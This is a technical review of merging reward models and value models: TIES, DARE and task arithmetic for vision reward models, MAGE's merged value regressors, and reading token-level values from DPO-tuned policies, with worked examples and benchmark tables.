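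The other model in the merge was Llama-3.2-Vision, which has an image encoder, a language model, and an adapter that feeds the encoder's output into the language model. That language model, Tulu-2.5-RM, and a second text reward model, Tulu-3-RM, all come from Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues took the encoder and the adapter from the vision model and the scalar head from the reward model, and merged only the transformer layers and the embeddings.

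The reward model's task vector is its transformer weights minus those of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B has no scalar head, so the head has no task vector and the merged model uses a full copy of it. The vision model's task vector is calculated in the same way. It reflects instruction tuning and not training on images, because Meta froze the language model while training the adapter. The ability to process images therefore comes from the encoder and the adapter, and the merged layers must stay similar enough to the originals for the adapter to work.

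Li and colleagues compared linear merging with three methods that use task vectors. The earlier example with four weights can illustrate these methods if the math model's numbers now stand for the vision model's. The reward model's weights differ from the starting weights by +0.8, −0.6, +0.1 and +0.2, and the vision model's by +0.1, +1.0, −0.2 and +0.4.

**Task arithmetic** multiplies each task vector by the same number $\lambda$ and adds the results to the starting model. With $\lambda = 1$, both task vectors are added at full size, and the four weights become 1.9, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6. This is already extrapolation, because the starting model's coefficient is negative.

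**TIES** tries to remove noise and conflicts first. It has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. The share that remains is called the density. At a density of 50%, the reward model keeps +0.8 and −0.6, on the first two weights, and the vision model keeps +1.0 and +0.4, on the second and fourth.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. On the second weight, −0.6 and +1.0 add up to +0.4, so the sign is positive.
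3. Average. For each weight, average only the changes that have the elected sign. This gives +0.8, +1.0, 0 and +0.4. Multiply by $\lambda$ and add the result to the starting weights.

When TIES merges more than two models, the sign it chooses for a weight can reflect broad agreement, but with only two, it keeps the larger of two conflicting changes and discards the smaller. If the vision model's weights moved farther from the starting model than the reward model's did, TIES would therefore delete mostly preference knowledge wherever the two conflict.

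**DARE** sets each change to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining changes by $1-p$ to compensate. With $p = 0.5$, one random draw might keep the reward model's first and third changes, doubled to +1.6 and +0.2, and the vision model's second and fourth, doubled to +2.0 and +0.8. DARE only prepares the task vectors, which the developer then combines by task arithmetic or TIES.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
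|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward model | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Vision model | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Linear merging, equal coefficients | 1.45 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Task arithmetic, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| TIES, density 50%, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| DARE + task arithmetic, one draw, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

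Over many draws, the last row would average to the task arithmetic row. A single draw is far off for any one weight, but each unit in a real network sums contributions from thousands of weights, so many of the errors cancel.

### How the coefficients were chosen

Li and colleagues chose the settings for each method using 400 preference pairs about images, with labels from another AI model. They tried eleven values of $\lambda$ for linear merging and for task arithmetic, and twelve combinations of $\lambda$ and density for each of the other methods. They used another 100 pairs to break ties.

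Across all settings, accuracy on the 400 pairs ranged from 46.5% to 58.0%. Guessing would score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so good settings were barely distinguishable from bad ones on this test. For task arithmetic with Tulu-2.5-RM, $\lambda = 0$ tied for first place with $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0$, neither task vector contributes, and the reward head sits on the starting model's transformer layers. On the extra pairs, $\lambda = 1$ did better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings differed between benchmarks and that a well-curated validation set matters.

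*UMM-RM* merges several parallel versions of a layer inside one reward model by weighted averaging. It learns most of the coefficients on calibration data while all other weights stay frozen, so it doesn't need a grid search. A developer could try the same with two separate models, but would still need calibration data that covers the new skill.

### Results on each benchmark

VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about images. For TextVQA and MMMU-Pro, Llama-3.2-Vision wrote eight answers to each question and the scorer picked one. TextVQA has questions about text in pictures, such as signs. MMMU-Pro has harder reasoning questions, and in its vision version the question is part of the picture. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for Tulu-2.5-RM and the second is for Tulu-3-RM.

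| Scorer | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro standard | MMMU-Pro vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Vision model alone | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 / 43.0 | 42.6 / 27.4 | 29.8 / 29.4 | 21.4 / 20.4 |
| Text reward model with a written description of the image | 43.8 / 46.7 | 43.2 / 38.3 | 30.9 / 31.3 | 23.4 / 23.7 |
| Linear merging | 51.0 / 51.5 | 54.7 / 45.8 | 27.8 / 29.1 | 22.1 / 19.0 |
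| Task arithmetic | 57.9 / 63.7 | 59.0 / 36.0 | 31.0 / 31.6 | 22.7 / 20.9 |
| TIES | 56.2 / 66.0 | 64.2 / 28.3 | 29.1 / 30.7 | 22.6 / 20.6 |
| DARE + task arithmetic | 59.7 / 65.4 | 58.8 / 36.1 | 30.3 / 30.2 | 22.4 / 20.9 |
| DARE + TIES | 57.4 / 63.2 | 57.3 / 56.9 | 31.6 / 31.4 | 22.0 / 21.8 |

The results on VL-RewardBench are the best argument for the method. Both of the original models do worse than guessing, while the best merged model gets 66.0%, about the same as GPT-4o's 65.8% in 2024. The merged models also use the image. When Li and colleagues removed the image, the TIES merge with Tulu-2.5-RM had its score fall from 56.2% to 42.7% on VL-RewardBench and from 64.2% to 40.9% on TextVQA.

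The results on the other benchmarks are less encouraging. On TextVQA, TIES gives the best result in the table with one reward model and nearly the worst with the other, where it scores 20 points below random choice. Tulu-3-RM on its own is just as bad at picking these short answers, and most of the merges have at least part of the same weakness. On the standard version of MMMU-Pro, the merges beat random choice by two or three points at most, and most of them do slightly better without the image. On the vision version, no merge does as well as having the vision model describe the image and giving the description to the text reward model. This method requires two models but no access to their weights.

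### What each technique needs

All four techniques need models that were trained from the same starting model and have matching architecture in the merged layers, which limits the choice of models. Li and colleagues used only Llama models because they found no suitable reward model built on Qwen, another family of open models.

| Technique | Are the starting model's weights needed? | Settings to choose on validation data |
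|---|---|---|
| Linear merging | No | One coefficient per model, summing to one |
| Task arithmetic | Yes | $\lambda$ |
| TIES | Yes | $\lambda$ and density |
| DARE | Yes | $\lambda$ and drop rate, plus the settings of the method that follows |

Access to the starting model also affected how Li and colleagues handled embeddings. For linear merging, they averaged the embeddings of tokens that both models have. For the other methods, they used the starting model's embedding for every token it has. Differences in results between linear merging and the other methods may therefore come partly from the embeddings.

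The merged model also needs a head that works with the output of the merged layers. In both projects only one ingredient had a scalar head, so that head was the obvious choice. An experiment in *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) supports taking the new skill from the shared layers and leaving the head unchanged. It used Laya, a small model that scores the options of a multiple-choice question, and versions of Laya fine-tuned for special skills. Replacing only the ordinary version's output-layer weights with a specialist's transferred practically none of the specialist's gain.

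Generative judges avoid the problem of the head because they are language models that write their verdicts in words, so they keep their ordinary output layer. Two judges from the same starting model therefore match in every layer. Li and colleagues cite Prometheus 2, an open judge from 2024, as a case in which merging worked.

### Do TIES and DARE beat plain averaging?

In Li and colleagues' table, TIES beats linear merging in seven of eight comparisons. But task arithmetic, which doesn't trim or drop anything, also beats linear merging in seven of eight, and TIES beats task arithmetic in only two. Adding DARE to task arithmetic helps in three comparisons, hurts in four and makes no difference in one.

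Task arithmetic probably outperforms linear merging because it can add both task vectors at full size, while linear merging has to shrink them so that its coefficients sum to one. With both reward models, $\lambda = 1$ did best on the validation pairs. At $\lambda = 0.5$, where task arithmetic reduces to an equal average, its validation accuracy was almost the same as that of linear merging (49.3% against 49.0% with Tulu-2.5-RM, and 51.0% against 50.8% with Tulu-3-RM).

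This is the only one of these comparisons that concerns reward models, since Lin and colleagues tested only weighted averaging. The closest other evidence comes from Laya, which also scores each candidate but learned from labeled answers instead of preferences. Khan and colleagues merged four specialists and measured how much of each one's gain survived. Averaging kept 52% of the gains (95% interval 38 to 64) and TIES kept 64% (50 to 76), but these intervals overlap. Adding all four task vectors at full size kept 42% and lowered general accuracy by 9 points, and DARE did not fix this. So full-size changes did harm with four models, although they seem to have helped with two. The merged models were also tested on support tickets that mix languages, which none of the models had trained on. There, the full-size merges, including TIES and DARE, lost up to 7.7 points, while the average stayed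 within 2.6 points of the ordinary model.

Research on models that generate text gives no consistent reason to prefer TIES or DARE, and some of the failures are severe:

- Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2026), in *Souper-Model*, merged language models that specialize in calling software tools. TIES and DARE scored 43% to 44% on a tool-use benchmark, below every one of the three models that went into them. A uniform average of selected models scored 74.0%, and a weighted average with tuned coefficients scored 76.5%.
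- *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) reports that TIES on its own never produced usable output in preliminary tests.
- *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that task arithmetic improved steadily as more models went into the merge, while TIES stayed close to the starting model's performance.
- *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) merged eight versions of T5-Large, each fine-tuned for a different language task. The average loss was 26.3 for plain averaging, 26.8 for TIES and 28.2 for DARE, with standard deviations of more than 20.

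In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran 384 merges with models of up to 64 billion weights and found that the merging methods behaved very similarly at the larger sizes. The finding is somewhat more credible because Yadav also led the paper that introduced TIES.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models to merge. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, merged all 190 pairs of 20 image classifiers with five methods and looked for properties that predict a good merge. The same property could help under one method and hurt under another. The most consistent predictor of a good merge was similar gradients, meaning that training would change the two models' weights in similar ways. If this carries over to reward models, a developer can't pick the best method in advance and has to test several on validation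 data that is better than 400 near-random pairs.

### Merging or training

An alternative to merging is to train the reward model on the new skill. In the Laya experiments, models trained on all the specialists' data together achieved 116% and 120% of the gains, roughly twice as much as any of the main merges. A developer who has the data and can afford the training run is probably better off training on the data than merging.

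*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for reward models that score how well a generated image fits a prompt. Training on preferences can make these models lose visual skills. HPSv3, a widely used reward model, predicts human preferences about 10 points better than the vision-language model it started from, but it scores 67% on a test of matching captions to images, compared with 83% for the starting model.

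Su and colleagues tried to recover the lost skill by averaging a smaller reward model of their own with its starting model. The two were linearly mode connected on preference accuracy, but no average beat the unmerged reward model. Visual understanding fell below a linear interpolation between the two models' scores, and it was especially poor when the starting model had most of the weight. Unlike the merges above, averaging with the starting model only shrinks the reward model's task vector and adds no task vector for the missing skill. The head may also contribute to the problem if merging gives it internal states that did not occur in its training.

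Su and colleagues succeeded by creating new training data. They converted existing visual reasoning datasets into preference pairs, each with one image and two descriptions, one right and one wrong. Mixing these with ordinary preference pairs improved both visual understanding and preference accuracy. Developers could convert many math and programming datasets in a similar way, by pairing a correct solution with a wrong one. This weakens the claim that the preference data doesn't exist, at least for skills where answers are clearly right or wrong. Merging still has an advantage when a developer can download a model but not the data used to train it.

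Process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, look like good candidates for merging, because labeling individual steps takes even more expert time than comparing finished answers. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) also mentions the cost of these labels, but it uses a merged checkpoint as a free teacher for a vision-language agent rather than merging process reward models. Nobody seems to have published a merged process reward model yet.

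## The case for training value regressors and merging them

A merged reward model can rank finished answers, but it can't reliably guide a language model's choice of next word. Guided decoding needs a value model for that, and a user who cares about several objectives needs a value for each. MAGE (Merge-And-GuidE), which Xie and colleagues published as a preprint in October 2025, trains a separate explicit value regressor for each objective, then merges the regressors in the proportions the user asks for.

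### Where value regressors came from

The simplest way to build a value regressor is to collect many answers, score each finished answer with a reward model, and train a network to predict that score from each prefix of the answer. Mudgal and colleagues call this network a prefix scorer and trace the approach to FUDGE, a 2021 method by Yang and Klein.

Training can give the first four words of an answer the same target as the whole answer because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the targets. Suppose ten training answers begin with "Mix the bleach with". Seven continue with "water" and receive a harmlessness reward of 1, and three continue with "ammonia" and receive −3. The best single prediction for the four words is the average, −0.2, which is their value as defined earlier.

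*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) proves this for math problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a partial solution is then the probability that it will end in a correct answer. The proof assumes the network can fit the average reward for every prefix in the training data. In practice, most long prefixes occur only once, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

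Yu and colleagues prefer values to labels for whether each step is correct, because a correct step can still make the answer unreachable. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers to make 24. If the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step 3 − 2 = 1 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 1, 1 and 4, which cannot make 24. A language model with 7 billion weights succeeded at this game 11% of the time when it always took its most likely next token, and 78.7% of the time when a value model chose among 20 candidates at each step.

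Mudgal and colleagues also tried using the actual reward as the target only at an answer's last token. At every earlier position, the target is the scorer's own average prediction one token later, weighted by the steered model's probabilities. This allows training on answers that the steered model didn't write. When the reward was the length of the answer, the predictions were much less noisy than with the FUDGE recipe. On human preferences, scorers trained either way picked the preferred answer in about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that had supplied their targets. The answers were complete, so the scorers were less accurate than the reward model even when they had no remaining text to predict.

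PPO trains a value model alongside the policy, so developers who have used it already have one, though most throw it away. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) used it to guide a tree search, which looks a few tokens ahead before choosing the next one. Compared with ordinary sampling from the same policy, the search raised the share of texts with the requested positive sentiment by 34 percentage points. For a helpful and harmless chatbot, the win rate in human evaluation rose by 5 points.

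PPO's value model is less convenient for merging, however. It predicts the reward for one particular policy, minus the KL penalties that policy has yet to incur. Regressors that predict only the reward are easier to combine. Mudgal and colleagues added the outputs of two scorers, one for helpfulness and harmlessness and one for length. This stopped the better answers from also getting longer, but lowered quality somewhat. Adding outputs requires running every scorer, while Xie and colleagues merge the weights and run one model.

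### The regressor in MAGE

Yu and colleagues' value model outputs a single number, the value of the text it has just processed. This works for them because they compare a few dozen whole reasoning steps. Guiding generation at every token requires many more evaluations. To compare "water" with "ammonia", a single-output model has to be run on the prefix once with each word appended. With 50 candidates at each position, a 128-token answer takes 6,400 evaluations.

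The regressor in MAGE takes only the prefix as input and returns a value for every token in the vocabulary. After "Mix the bleach with", one pass gives the values of "water", "ammonia" and every other token, so the same answer takes 128 evaluations. Xie and colleagues present this as an improvement on the prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues, which they say has a single output. But Mudgal and colleagues count one call to the scorer per token written, which suggests that their scorer also returned all the values together. MAGE's design does need fewer evaluations than a single-output scorer would, but it may not be new.

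The loss is the squared error against the final reward, summed over all positions in the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y,\theta)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\Big(V_\theta(x,y_{<t})[y_t]-r(x,y)\Big)^2.$$

Here $V_\theta(x,y_{<t})$ is the full list of values, and $[y_t]$ selects the entry for the token that came next. If a training answer continues with "water" and earns a reward of 1, the loss pulls the entry for "water" toward 1.

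Each position in the training data provides a target for only one token's value. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the values of the other 31,999 depend on generalisation. A token that rarely follows similar text in the training data may therefore get an arbitrary value. Guided decoding limits the effect of such values by multiplying in the steered model's own probability, which is usually tiny for these tokens. A high guidance strength weakens this protection.

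The training data raises another problem. Xie and colleagues describe the training as regression on the preference data, so the regressors learn how answers in that dataset tend to turn out. Mudgal and colleagues' guarantee for the FUDGE recipe applies when the steered model writes the training answers. MAGE can't meet that condition for every user, because each user gets a different steered model. The mismatch may not matter much in practice, since when Mudgal and colleagues transferred their scorer to other language models, it did about as well as best-of-$N$ sampling with the reward model.

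Training one regressor took 22 GPU hours on average, so the five objectives in the experiments needed about 110. The regressors for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour reached a validation accuracy of around 80% within a few thousand steps. The faithfulness regressor, which scores summaries on whether they stick to their source, took much longer and fluctuated more. Xie and colleagues suggest that faithfulness is harder to predict because it depends on facts.

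### The pipeline and the experiments

All the models in the main experiments come from Llama-2-7B. A developer prepares and runs MAGE as follows:

1. Fine-tune Llama-2-7B on the preferred answers for the task.
2. Tune one policy per objective with PPO, and train one regressor per objective.
3. When a user sets preference weights, merge the policies into a steered model for that user. The method for this step is Bone Soup, whose policies learn from mixtures of the rewards.
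4. Merge the regressors, with the preference weights as coefficients: $\theta_{\text{merged}}=\sum_i \mu_i\theta_i$.
5. At each token, apply the guided-decoding rule with the merged regressor's values and a guidance strength $\gamma$, and choose the top-scoring token.

Unlike the models combined in the math and vision merges, the regressors in step 4 all have output layers of the same shape, so the developer can average those layers too. Step 5 roughly doubles the computation per token because two models of the same size have to run.

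Xie and colleagues tested three trade-offs. Two, helpfulness against harmlessness and helpfulness against humour, use conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with answers of up to 128 tokens. For the third, faithfulness against a general score for summary quality, the model summarises Reddit posts in up to 48 tokens. They say they tested ten preference settings for each trade-off, although several of the reported fronts have eleven points. They chose $\gamma$ for each task from five values between 0.1 and 5.

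The rewards come from small open models. GPT-2 models score helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality, a BART model scores faithfulness, and a DistilBERT model trained to distinguish jokes from other text scores humour. The same models are also used to evaluate the results, so a method can improve its score by exploiting their errors.

As a check, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from MAGE and from Rewarded Soups with those of the fine-tuned starting point. Rewarded Soups merges single-reward policies and uses no guidance. On both conversation trade-offs, MAGE with merged regressors had higher win rates than Rewarded Soups across almost the whole front, which makes it less likely that MAGE only exploits the small scorers. But MAGE differs from Rewarded Soups in the model it steers as well as in its use of guidance, so this comparison doesn't show how much the regressors contributed.

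### Why the steered model has to change too

Keeping one steered model for everybody and leaving all the adapting to the merged regressor would be simpler, but it can fail when the steered model gives a preferred word a very low probability. Suppose the steered model gives a dull opening word a probability of 0.5 and a witty one 0.001. Under the decoding rule, at a guidance strength of 1, the witty word scores higher only if its value exceeds the dull word's by more than $\ln 500$, or about 6.2. Raising the strength to 5 reduces the required gap to about 1.2, but it also multiplies the regressor's errors by five. If the steered model already gave the witty word a probability of 0.1, a gap of about 1.6 would be enough at a strength of 1.

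Xie and colleagues tested this on the summaries. They took three fixed models (the ordinary fine-tuned model, a policy tuned for faithfulness and a policy tuned for summary quality) and guided each with an explicit value model at a range of strengths. Each model's results stayed in a small cluster. When they merged a new steered model for each preference setting, the results formed a much wider and better front.

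The full results point the same way. The table gives hypervolumes, which are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Helpful–harmless | Helpful–humour | Faithful–summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 6.053 | 8.538 | 2.048 |
| Bone Soup without guidance | 6.873 | 9.457 | 2.563 |
| Bone Soup guided by merged regressors | 7.036 | 10.088 | 2.501 |

Replacing Rewarded Soups with Bone Soup changes only the steered model and raises the hypervolume by 14%, 11% and 25% on the three trade-offs. Adding the merged regressors raises it by a further 2% and 7% on the two conversation trade-offs but lowers it by 2% on the summaries. Most of the improvement therefore comes from merging policies, and the regressors make a clear difference only for humour.

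Even these differences are uncertain, because the results table gives no spread over repeated training runs and a change of 2% in either direction could be luck. The results also come from a single preprint and a model that Meta released in 2023. Answers of 48 or 128 tokens are short by current standards, and in a longer answer the final reward is less informative about any one early token.

The regressors also helped least on the summary trade-off, and faithfulness was the hardest objective to learn. Weak regressors could explain part of the clustering that Xie and colleagues attribute to the fixed steered models. Other work shows that guidance can change a fixed model's output substantially if it chooses among longer pieces of text. Mudgal and colleagues found that guiding every token improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little, but sampling several continuations of, say, 32 tokens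 and keeping the one with the highest value improved them substantially. Liu and colleagues' tree search also worked with a fixed policy. Both approaches require more computation for each answer, while MAGE requires a separate merged model for each preference setting, so users with different settings can't share one copy of the weights.

### Testing value models for linear mode connectivity

Merging regressors makes sense only if models with weights between theirs also perform well. Xie and colleagues adapted the test for linear mode connectivity to value models. They took two regressors trained from the same checkpoint for different objectives, interpolated between their weights at several points, and used each merged model to guide a language model. They then scored the resulting text on both objectives and checked whether either score fell below the straight line between the scores obtained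 with the two original regressors.

The test measures the quality of text from guided decoding, not whether the merged regressor still predicts rewards accurately. This is reasonable because decoding depends mainly on the relative values of the likely tokens. If the merged regressor overestimated every value by the same amount, decoding would choose the same tokens.

The reward curves lay clearly above the straight line for helpfulness against harmlessness and helpfulness against humour. For faithfulness against summary quality, most points lay above it but a few fell slightly below. Those few points fail Xie and colleagues' own definition, which requires the property to hold at every point on the line and for every objective. They would probably meet Song and Zheng's looser definition. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the dips are noise or a sign that these two regressors merge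 less well.

The curves for policy-based value models had similar shapes. This supports the idea that value models trained from the same starting model can be merged, and it makes a merged regressor a plausible substitute for an ensemble. It doesn't guarantee that the merged regressor will weight each objective as the user asked.

### Rewards on different scales

A regressor trained by squared error learns the units of its reward, so regressors inherit the problem of mismatched score ranges from reward models.

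Mudgal and colleagues' two rewards illustrate this. Their length reward is the logarithm of the number of tokens divided by 1,024, so doubling an answer's length adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Their reward for helpfulness and harmlessness is the logarithm of a probability, so raising that probability from 50% to 60% adds only 0.18. With equal positive weights, doubling the length would count almost four times as much as this improvement in quality.

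Differences in reward scale can severely distort a user's controls. Suppose helpfulness values typically vary by 2 points between candidate tokens and humour values by 0.2. If the system adds the weighted values, a user who sets humour to 0.8 and helpfulness to 0.2 gets typical contributions of 0.16 from humour and 0.4 from helpfulness. Humour matches helpfulness only when its weight reaches about 0.91. Merging model weights is not the same as adding outputs, so the crossover would differ, but the reward with the larger scale would probably still have too much influence.

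In this example, moving the weights toward humour also weakens the guidance, because the combined values shrink and the same $\gamma$ has less effect on the text. Values can also be too large. Liu and colleagues found that values in the tens could stop their tree search from exploring, which left it no better than always taking the most likely token. They fixed this by starting each new branch with the value of the text before it instead of zero.

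The usual remedy is to standardise each reward before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Only the division matters here, because subtracting a constant from every value doesn't change which token is chosen. If the regressors are already trained, a developer can instead divide the weights and biases of each linear output layer by the standard deviation of that regressor's values before merging.

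The controllability score can't show whether such a correction is needed, because a user whose humour setting has almost no effect until 0.9 could still get a perfect score.

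## The case for reading value from a preference-optimised policy

MAGE merges several tuned policies into a steered model before guidance begins, and its regressors then need separate training. Xie and colleagues therefore also tested a version without regressors, which gets its values from tuned policies. If tuning for harmlessness made "water" more likely and "ammonia" less likely after "Mix the bleach with", the change in probabilities carries information about what each word leads to. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) worked out what that information is.

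### From the objective to a value

PPO and DPO both aim to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The original derivation of DPO, by Rafailov and colleagues, treats the whole answer as one choice, while the 2024 derivation treats each token as a separate choice.

Let $s$ be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and $z$ a possible next token. The reward $r(s,z)$ is zero until the last token of the answer. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best result any policy can expect from $s$ onward, counting both the final reward and the penalties still to come. After the last token, $V^*$ is zero. A policy that picks $z$ with probability $\pi(z \mid s)$, and continues in the best possible way afterwards, can expect

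$$\sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\left[\, r(s,z) + V^*(s,z) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} \right],$$

where $V^*(s,z)$ is the value after adding $z$. The probabilities that make this sum as large as possible have the same form as DPO's solution for whole answers. Each one is the reference probability times an exponential, rescaled so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^*(z \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\, \exp\big((r(s,z) + V^*(s,z))/\beta\big)}{\sum_{z'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z' \mid s)\, \exp\big((r(s,z') + V^*(s,z'))/\beta\big)}.$$

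Putting these probabilities back into the first formula gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the denominator. This is the best result anyone can expect from $s$, so it equals $V^*(s)$, and the denominator equals $\exp(V^*(s)/\beta)$. Taking logarithms then gives the central result:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} = r(s,z) + V^*(s,z) - V^*(s).$$

The scaled log-ratio for one token is the reward at that step, plus the next value, minus the current value.

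In the sum over a whole answer, almost everything cancels. For three tokens, the sum is $(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + (r - V_2)$, which leaves $r - V_0$. In general,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

for a finished answer. This is DPO's formula again, and $V^*(x)$ is the term that depends on the prompt alone. For an unfinished answer, the same sum gives the value of the text so far minus $V^*(x)$.

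### Why one token's log-ratio is an advantage

Reinforcement learning researchers call the right-hand side of the one-token formula an advantage, which measures how much better a choice is than the expected result at that point. This invented example uses the prefix "Mix the bleach with", $\beta = 1$ and three possible next words. "Cold" would be the start of "cold water".

| Next word | Reference probability | Value after the word | Tuned probability | Log-ratio |
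|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.60 | 1 | 0.684 | +0.13 |
| cold | 0.10 | 2 | 0.310 | +1.13 |
| ammonia | 0.30 | −3 | 0.006 | −3.87 |

The value of the prefix is $\ln(0.6e^{1} + 0.1e^{2} + 0.3e^{-3}) \approx 0.87$, and each log-ratio is the value after the word minus 0.87, so the three words have the same order and gaps in both columns. Guided decoding depends only on the gaps, because subtracting 0.87 from every candidate's value multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves the choice unchanged.

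However, comparing the log-ratios of tokens from different prefixes can be very misleading. Suppose the answer already contains "ammonia", giving it a value of −3, and the next token begins a warning that raises the value to −2.5. That token's log-ratio is +0.5, higher than the +0.13 for "water", although the answer with water is far better. To compare different partial answers, a developer has to add up the log-ratios from the prompt onward. The sum is −3.37 for the answer with ammonia and the start of the warning, and +0.13 for the one with water.

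The table also shows why the method needs the reference policy. The tuned policy writes "water" more than twice as often as "cold", although "cold" has the higher value, because "water" was much more common under the reference policy. Dividing by the reference probability corrects for that difference.

$V^*$ also differs from the value an explicit regressor learns, which is an average reward without the penalty. The average of the three values here is −0.1 under the reference policy and 1.28 under the tuned policy. Subtracting the penalty of 0.42 for changing the probabilities from the tuned policy's average gives a $V^*$ of 0.87. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and moves $V^*$ toward the value of the best available word, while a larger $\beta$ moves it toward the reference policy's average.

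### Does a real policy contain this signal?

The derivation assumes an optimal policy, which no real training run produces. Rafailov and colleagues show that under mild assumptions any language model is the optimal policy for some reward. The log-ratio is therefore always an advantage for some reward, but perhaps not the one the developer intended. With unlimited comparisons of whole answers, DPO would get every token's log-ratio right, because the probabilities of all the answers determine the probability of each next token. When data is limited, the accuracy of these log-ratios depends on how well the model generalises.

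Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they tuned with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers altered a correct summary to say that the offer was $250,000 for a management position. The token log-ratios changed at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the example was hand-picked, and the researchers call for a larger study.

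Search provided another test of the signal. In theory, searching for a continuation with a high reward and a low penalty is the same as searching for the one to which the tuned policy assigns the highest probability. Beam search does this by keeping several partial answers at once and extending the most probable ones. With five partial answers, it raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15% over ordinary generation, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, a typical sign that search is exploiting errors in a learned reward.

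### Guiding and merging with policies

For guided decoding, Xie and colleagues multiply the steered model's probability for each token by a power of the ratio between the tuned and reference probabilities, and pick the token with the highest result:

$$\pi_{\text{steered}}(z \mid s)\cdot\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The factor $\beta$ is missing because the guidance strength $\gamma$ can absorb it. Earlier researchers used the same re-weighting to sample tokens, under the names "emulated fine-tuning" and "proxy tuning".

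If the steered model is the reference policy, a strength of 1 just reproduces the tuned policy. In the bleach example, a strength of 2 would raise the probability of "cold" to 55%. Guidance at ordinary strength is therefore useful mainly when the steered model differs from the reference policy. The two differ in MAGE because the steered model is a Bone Soup merge.

To combine several objectives, Xie and colleagues average the weights of the tuned policies and leave the reference policy unchanged:

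$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \sum_i \mu_i \theta_i, \qquad \theta_{\text{ref}} \text{ fixed}.$$

All the policies started from the same fine-tuned model, which is the reference for each. Averaging identical copies of the reference returns the same model, since the preference weights $\mu_i$ sum to one. If the policies had different references, there would be no obvious choice for the denominator, and the link to a value would be lost.

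Like generative judges, policies have no scalar head to complicate the merge, but mismatched scales are still a problem. The raw log-ratio is the advantage divided by $\beta$, so a policy tuned with a weak penalty or a large reward has larger log-ratios and may dominate the merge.

Averaging implicit values also overestimates the combined value when the objectives favour different continuations, even if the policies are perfect. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to continue an answer in two ways, one earning 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the other earning the reverse. With $\beta = 1$, $V^*$ is 1.43 for each objective, because each value assumes that a policy tuned for that objective alone will write the rest. The average of the two values is also 1.43. But for a user who weights the objectives equally, both continuations earn 1, so the correct value is 1. Two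 regressors that each predicted the reference policy's average reward for one objective would both give 1, so their average would be correct.

### Savings and costs

The main attraction is that a developer who already has the policies doesn't have to train anything else, which would save the 110 GPU hours that MAGE's regressors took to train. The saving is smaller if the developer has only Bone Soup's mixed-reward policies and wants to read value from single-reward ones, because those need their own PPO runs.

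Policies may also give better estimates for rare tokens, for which a regressor has few direct targets. A policy's probabilities must sum to one, so a training step that raises one token's probability lowers others. Both policies therefore assign a meaningful probability to every token, although the ratio between two tiny probabilities can still be inaccurate.

Reading value from a preference-optimised policy requires extra computation during generation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, count the computation for a method that uses implicit values at every token. The steered model, the tuned policy and the reference policy each need a forward pass (one run of the network). When all the models are the same size, as in MAGE, implicit guidance therefore takes three passes per token, compared with two for a merged regressor.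 Merging still helps, because without it five objectives would need five tuned policies, the reference policy and the steered model.

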